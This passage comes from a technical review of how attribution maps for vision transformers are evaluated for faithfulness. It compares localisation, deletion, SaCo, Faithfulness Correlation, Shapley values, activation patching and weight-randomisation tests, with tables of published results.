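They recommend comparing the share of relevance inside the object with the share of the picture it covers. If a box covers 60% of the picture, a uniform map scores 0.60, so a score of 0.70 is only a small improvement. This was the only one of their localisation measures that still distinguished between the methods, though they computed it with boxes instead of exact masks. The comparison removes the advantage of large objects, but a map that concentrates relevance in the centre of the picture can still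 beat a uniform map when the object is central.

The routing-game study uses test images from the same dataset but has no blob among its baselines, so it's hard to say how much of a share such as 0.711 could be reached without any knowledge of the model. The plain gradient's share of 0.411 is at best a rough guide to this.

Pictures with several objects or with objects near the edge would make a harder test. The 2 × 2 grid already has this advantage, because a blob in the middle puts exactly a quarter of its relevance in each picture. However, the classifier processes all four pictures at once, and attention can bring content from the other three into any token. If a patch of grass in the next picture raises the score for "horse", a faithful map should highlight it, and the grid test would count that as an error.

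## Which tests can show that an attribution is faithful?

Localisation scores cannot show whether a map is faithful, because a model may rely on something outside the object. More direct tests exist, but they often rank the same methods differently because each checks a different property a faithful map should have.

### A correct sum is easy to get

Conservation means that relevance is measured in the same units as the score, but it is a weak test. A map that gives each of the 196 patches exactly 1/196 of the score conserves it for every image and contains no information about where the evidence is. Adding the right constant to every patch makes any map conserve the score. This leaves the order of the patches unchanged, so the Pointing Game and all deletion tests give the same results. Conversely, subtracting a map's average from every patch makes the map sum to zero, which breaks conservation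 for any nonzero score but leaves the peak where it was.

A correct total is therefore informative only if it follows from the rules in every layer. Nishankar and colleagues checked HiLRP's rules in a high-precision reference implementation, where patch merging conserved relevance to within about $3 \cdot 10^{-16}$. This kind of check finds programming errors and missing rules, but it can't show that the rules give relevance to the right patches.

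### Removing pixels in order

Deletion and pixel flipping test an attribution map directly on the model by removing parts of the image and measuring the change in the class score. If removing the top-ranked region barely changes the score, either the ranking or the method of removal is flawed.

When removing pixels lowers a ViT's confidence, it is hard to rule out the method of removal as the cause, because a ViT trained on photographs has rarely seen pictures with many pixels greyed out. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) ranked the pixels in a picture of a linnet in three ways: by relevance and gradient (the first method of Chefer and colleagues), by the attention weights of the last block, and at random. With each ranking, removing the first 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9. Removing the rest changed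 little, so most of the confidence curve was the same for all three maps, and all three scored well.

Across three datasets and three ViTs, random attribution maps scored about as well as several established methods on the usual removal measures, and sometimes better. One likely reason is that a random map's top-ranked pixels are scattered across every patch. Removing the top tenth of them therefore damages every token, while removing the top tenth of a patch-level map leaves most tokens intact.

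Stopping the test early reduces this problem, and the routing-game study measured only the first 5% and 20% of removals. It also helps to run the test in both orders and take the difference between the curves, as Achtibat and colleagues did. A random map then scores close to zero, so the criticism by Wu and colleagues applies mainly to measures that use a single order.

The order in which a test removes pixels can also reverse a method's ranking. Wu and colleagues compared ten methods and found that Integrated Gradients did best on the three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first and worst on the one that removes the least relevant first.

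In a milder case, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared its own method, BiCAM, with AGCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that also uses attention, by removing all 196 patches of ImageNet pictures one by one. AGCAM was slightly better when the most important patches were removed first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better). BiCAM was better when the least important were removed first (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better). Subtracting the first score from the second puts BiCAM ahead but hides AGCAM's advantage in finding the most important patches.

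The measurement also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They pasted in regions from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. Wu and colleagues used the picture's average colour, and *What Helps—and What Hurts* used zeros. None of these is neutral. An average grey may hardly change the side of an elephant, and a hard-edged square adds edges that the photograph did not have.

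### Comparing groups of pixels one at a time

An ordinary deletion test removes the sky from a picture of an elephant only after removing the elephant, so it never measures the effect of removing the sky alone. Wu and colleagues designed a measure called SaCo to avoid this. It sorts the pixels by relevance, divides them into ten equal-sized groups and removes each group separately from the intact picture.

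Let $s_i$ be the total relevance of group $i$ and $d_i$ the drop in the model's confidence when only that group is missing. SaCo compares every pair of groups:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The groups run from most to least relevant, so $s_i - s_j$ is never negative. Each pair adds this difference to the score if the more relevant group also has the larger effect, and subtracts it if the effect is smaller. Suppose three groups have relevances of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly ranked above the other two, which adds 3 and 5. The second is wrongly ranked above the third, which subtracts 2. Dividing the total of 6 by the sum of the three differences, 10, gives a score of 0.6. A perfect order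 scores 1, and a random map scores about 0 on average.

SaCo's rankings correlated at 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the older removal measures, which correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. The table shows some of the ImageNet scores, averaged over three ViTs, for three different numbers of groups.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
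| Relevance and gradient | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Last-block attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |

By this measure, CP-LRP is no better than a random map, and GAE is the best method in the table. But in the pixel-flipping tests by Achtibat and colleagues on ViT-B/16, CP-LRP with the epsilon rule performed about as well as GAE, and with the gamma rule it performed far better.

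The missing gamma rule may explain part of this disagreement, since Wu and colleagues cite the original version of CP-LRP, which doesn't use it. Resolution may explain another part. GAE gives neighbouring pixels similar values, so each of its groups covers connected areas. A noisy pixel-level map scatters every group across the whole picture, so removing any of them does similar damage. Averaging all maps over the same patches before the test would show how much resolution matters.

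SaCo has other weaknesses. A pair counts in full even if the two effects differ by a tiny amount that could be noise. Adding a constant to every pixel's attribution leaves the score unchanged, so SaCo can't check whether a map has the right sum. Because it removes one group at a time, it can miss evidence that also appears in another group.

### Faithfulness Correlation

Another popular measure, Faithfulness Correlation, removes many random sets of pixels and correlates the total relevance of each set with the resulting change in the score. If the score were a sum of pixel contributions, a correct map would have a correlation of 1.

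The measure hardly distinguishes between methods. Nishankar and colleagues computed it for 118 combinations of model and method when they tested HiLRP. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the scores for individual images typically had a standard deviation of 0.23. They conclude that the measure is within noise of zero for every combination, and that methods that localise accurately score no better than those that don't.

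This comparison uses the spread between single images, which is larger than the uncertainty of an average. With 100 images per combination, the standard error would be about 0.023, so an average of 0.085 is probably not due to chance alone. But a correlation this small is of little use for choosing a method, and the score for a single image is almost uninformative. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks by an overlapping team, also found that the measure separates methods poorly.

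Nishankar and colleagues blame the robustness of modern ViTs, whose scores barely change when part of the picture is missing. That can't be the full explanation, because removing many of the most relevant pixels lowers a ViT's score a great deal. Random sets of pixels may be the larger problem. Each set mixes object and background, so the sets differ little in total relevance, and how the holes break up the picture may matter more than which pixels are missing.

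### Redundant evidence and joint evidence

Leave-one-out depends only on what the model computes and needs no propagation rules, but it misses redundant evidence. If either of two patches is enough for the model to recognise a horse, both appear irrelevant.

One could instead insert a single patch into a blank picture. This finds redundant evidence but fails when the model needs several patches together. Shapley values handle both cases. The table shows the value each approach gives each of the two patches when the full picture scores 1 and the blank picture scores 0.

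| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one patch | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Insert one patch | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the score in both columns. They also give equal credit to patches with the same effect and none to patches that never change the score. These properties make them an attractive reference. But the Shapley values are the same in both columns, so they cannot show whether one piece of evidence was enough or the model needed both. Single removals and insertions, in the first two rows, do show the difference, which is a reason to report them as well.

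Nishankar and colleagues divided each of 50 images into larger segments and estimated the segments' Shapley values from 64 random orders. They then measured the rank correlation between these values and the relevance that each method assigned to the segments.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
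| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.06, so HiLRP and Grad-CAM are tied on Swin-T and PVT-v2. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP is clearly ahead of Grad-CAM, which also localised objects badly on that network. Because the two tests are unrelated, together they are stronger evidence that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 than either is alone.

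The table includes no method that sends relevance through the softmax, so it can't settle the dispute about attention or show whether AttnLRP would agree with the Shapley values more closely than HiLRP does. Shapley values include a patch's effect on the attention weights, which HiLRP leaves out by design. This omission and errors in the estimated Shapley values could each explain some of the gap between 0.53 and 1, but nobody has separated the two.

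Like the results of any removal test, the estimates also depend on how one simulates a missing segment. Because rank correlation ignores scale, a map can have a perfect rank correlation with the Shapley values and still have the wrong sum.

### Inserting a patch's internal activations

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, try to avoid the weaknesses of both removal and insertion by changing the network's internal state instead of the image. They argue that inserting a single patch into a blank image fails because the patch's token never exchanges information with its neighbours, so the model does not build the evidence it normally would from them.

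Izadi and colleagues' method, CAAP, runs the model once on the photograph and once on a plain white image, and stores the tokens from each layer. For each patch, it replaces the white image's tokens with the photograph's tokens for that patch and its eight neighbours, using the first two thirds of the layers. The class token then gathers information from this mixture, and the resulting class score is the patch's relevance. CAAP scores all patches in one pass by giving each its own class token and preventing these class tokens from attending to each other.

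They stop at two thirds of the depth because attention changes through the network. In the early layers, patches of an object increasingly attend to one another. In later layers, they attend more to the background, and their tokens describe their own locations less well. In tests with different stopping points, scores peaked at intermediate layers on all four models. Inserting a single token without its neighbours gave the worst results.

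The main comparison used 500 ImageNet pictures. The score was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, and higher scores are better. Insertion starts with a blurred picture and reveals the most relevant pixels first. In this comparison, LibraGrad corrects a version of Gradient×Input that combines several layers, and ViT-CX masks patch embeddings and measures the effect.

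| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |
| Relevance and gradient | 14.8 | 22.2 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| ViT-CX | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| LibraGrad | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

CAAP performs best on three of the four models, by 8 to 11 points. The measure has two parts, and on DeiT3-L/16 CAAP ranks first on deletion but only fifth on insertion. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP or CP-LRP. It also relies on deletion, which Izadi and colleagues themselves criticise for underestimating redundant evidence.

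Intervening on tokens gives direct evidence of how they can affect the output. It does not show which pixels their information came from, so CAAP, like rollout, could credit a patch of sky with information that its token received from elsewhere in the image.

CAAP also leaves out competition for attention within the photograph. Suppose a patch lowers the score only by drawing attention away from the horse. The white image has no horse, so CAAP misses this effect. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures the effects of patches one at a time and does not fully model interactions between them. Mixing the photograph with the white image also puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own, although the type of blank image made little difference to CAAP's deletion and insertion scores.

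### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test changes the model rather than the image. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the attribution map. If the map looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the model has learned.

*Playing the Network Backward* ran this test on ViT-B/16 with 565 images. The table compares the maps of the trained and randomised networks by the rank correlation of the pixels' relevance, ignoring its sign, and by the correlation between the maps' edge patterns. Values near zero mean that the map changed completely.

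| Method | Rank correlation | Edge patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| GAE | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| DAVE | 0.178 | 0.323 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| Routing game, tuned | 0.450 | 0.310 |
| Routing game, untuned | 0.454 | 0.469 |

The untuned routing game keeps the highest rank correlation of all the methods tested. The patterns in its maps therefore partly survive without the trained weights, which is a serious drawback for checking what a classifier has learned. KernelSHAP's edge patterns survive because it divides the image into regions along visible edges before running the model, so the outlines don't depend on the model.

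A low correlation after randomisation does not show that an attribution is good. The plain gradient does almost perfectly on the randomisation test but poorly at pixel flipping. Binder and colleagues found the same conflict on convolutional networks, where several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient in removal tests but changed less after randomisation.

The first problem is that a method can pass by producing noise, because two unrelated noisy maps have no correlation. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM, the measure of image similarity that the original test used.

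The second reason is that a randomised network still has much in common with the trained one. Skip connections carry features past the random weights unchanged. In a ResNet-34 with one randomised layer, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Strong features also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a layer has two sets with the same number of activations, one set is ten times as strong as the other, and the stronger set contributes positively to a neuron. The estimated chance that the weaker set contributes more is about 3%. This estimate assumes that activations are never negative, which doesn't hold in a ViT, but the argument about skip connections applies to every ViT block.

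The ViT test also randomised only some of the model's parameters. The layer normalisation parameters, the query, key and value projections, the position embeddings and the class token kept their trained values, which may explain some of the correlation of 0.454. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

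### When the routes change but the map does not

*Playing the Network Backward* adds a second measurement to this test. In the routing game, a map sums up many backward routes from the class score to the pixels. One can compare the routes themselves by their Hellinger distance:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

Here $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of route $\zeta$ in the two networks. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no route in common.

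After randomisation, the distance between routes rose at the first changed layer and then levelled off near its value for two completely random networks, while the maps kept part of their structure. If a trained network sends all its traffic to one pixel through neuron A, and a random network sends it to the same pixel through neuron B, the two maps are identical but the distance between the routes is 1.

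The distance shows that the backward calculation depends on the weights, but the correlation shows that much of this dependence disappears when the routes are added up at the pixels. The paper accepts that the map still fails the test and that the distance result doesn't make it suitable for debugging a model.

Small differences in each layer can also produce a large distance between complete routes. If the routing probabilities of two networks overlap by 90% in each of 24 layers, their complete routes overlap by $0.9^{24}$, or 8%, which gives a distance of 0.96. Even within a single trained ViT, the average distance between the routes for two pictures was 0.79 when they belonged to the same class and 0.88 when they belonged to different classes. The rise in distance after randomisation is therefore weak evidence that the routes describe what the model has learned.

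### Faithfulness as stability

Hu and colleagues use "faithful" for a different property. They call a ViT's attention faithful if, for every small change to the image up to a given size, the patches with the highest attention stay mostly the same and the model's predicted probabilities stay close to the original ones. To achieve this, they add noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model before the ViT processes the image.

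Stability alone is weak evidence, since a map that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable. The second condition concerns the model's predictions, so it can't rule out such a map either. Adding noise and then denoising also changes the system, so the resulting maps explain the ViT combined with these steps instead of the original ViT. If one method is "more faithful" than another in this sense, we still know little about how it would do in a removal test.

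### What a ViT with known evidence could decide

Synthetic images could help settle these disagreements, because researchers choose where the evidence goes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so the paper counts any relevance outside the shape as an error.

That assumption is reasonable but not certain. A background with no information about the class can still affect the score for a particular picture, for example by drawing attention away from the triangle or by containing something that looks like a square. The pixels that predict the class may also differ from the ones the model uses, since a model might recognise triangles by a single corner.

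Synthetic pictures also avoid both problems, because researchers can draw the same scene again without the shape, or with a different background, and measure how the score changes. If the model was trained on such scenes, the new picture resembles its training data. With FunnyBirds, the collection of synthetic birds, researchers can do this for single body parts, and its published tests include a ViT.

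With a ViT trained on pictures like these, researchers could plant evidence for the cases in which the criteria disagree.

| Planted evidence | Criteria in conflict | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| One shape that is easy to redraw or leave out | Deletion with grey, average colour or blur | Which replacement comes closest to real removal |
| Two copies of a shape, each enough for the class | Leave-one-out and Shapley values | Whether a method finds both copies |
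| A small tag in the corner that decides the class | Localisation and deletion | Whether a method highlights the tag or the object |
| One strong cue and several weak ones | Removing the most or the least relevant pixels first | Which part of its ranking a method gets wrong |
| A patch that affects only the attention weights | Conservation with fixed weights and leave-one-out | Whether AttnLRP's extra rules find the patch with the right sign |

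The last case would probably need a small network with some weights set by hand, because ordinary training gives no control over which route the model uses. This case would also be the most direct test of the dispute between CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

Even complete knowledge of the network would not determine how to divide credit between two patches when the score depends on both together, so giving them equal shares is a convention. The results might also not carry over to larger models, because a small ViT trained on triangles may never develop the high-norm background tokens of a large one. These tokens are among the places where the methods differ most.
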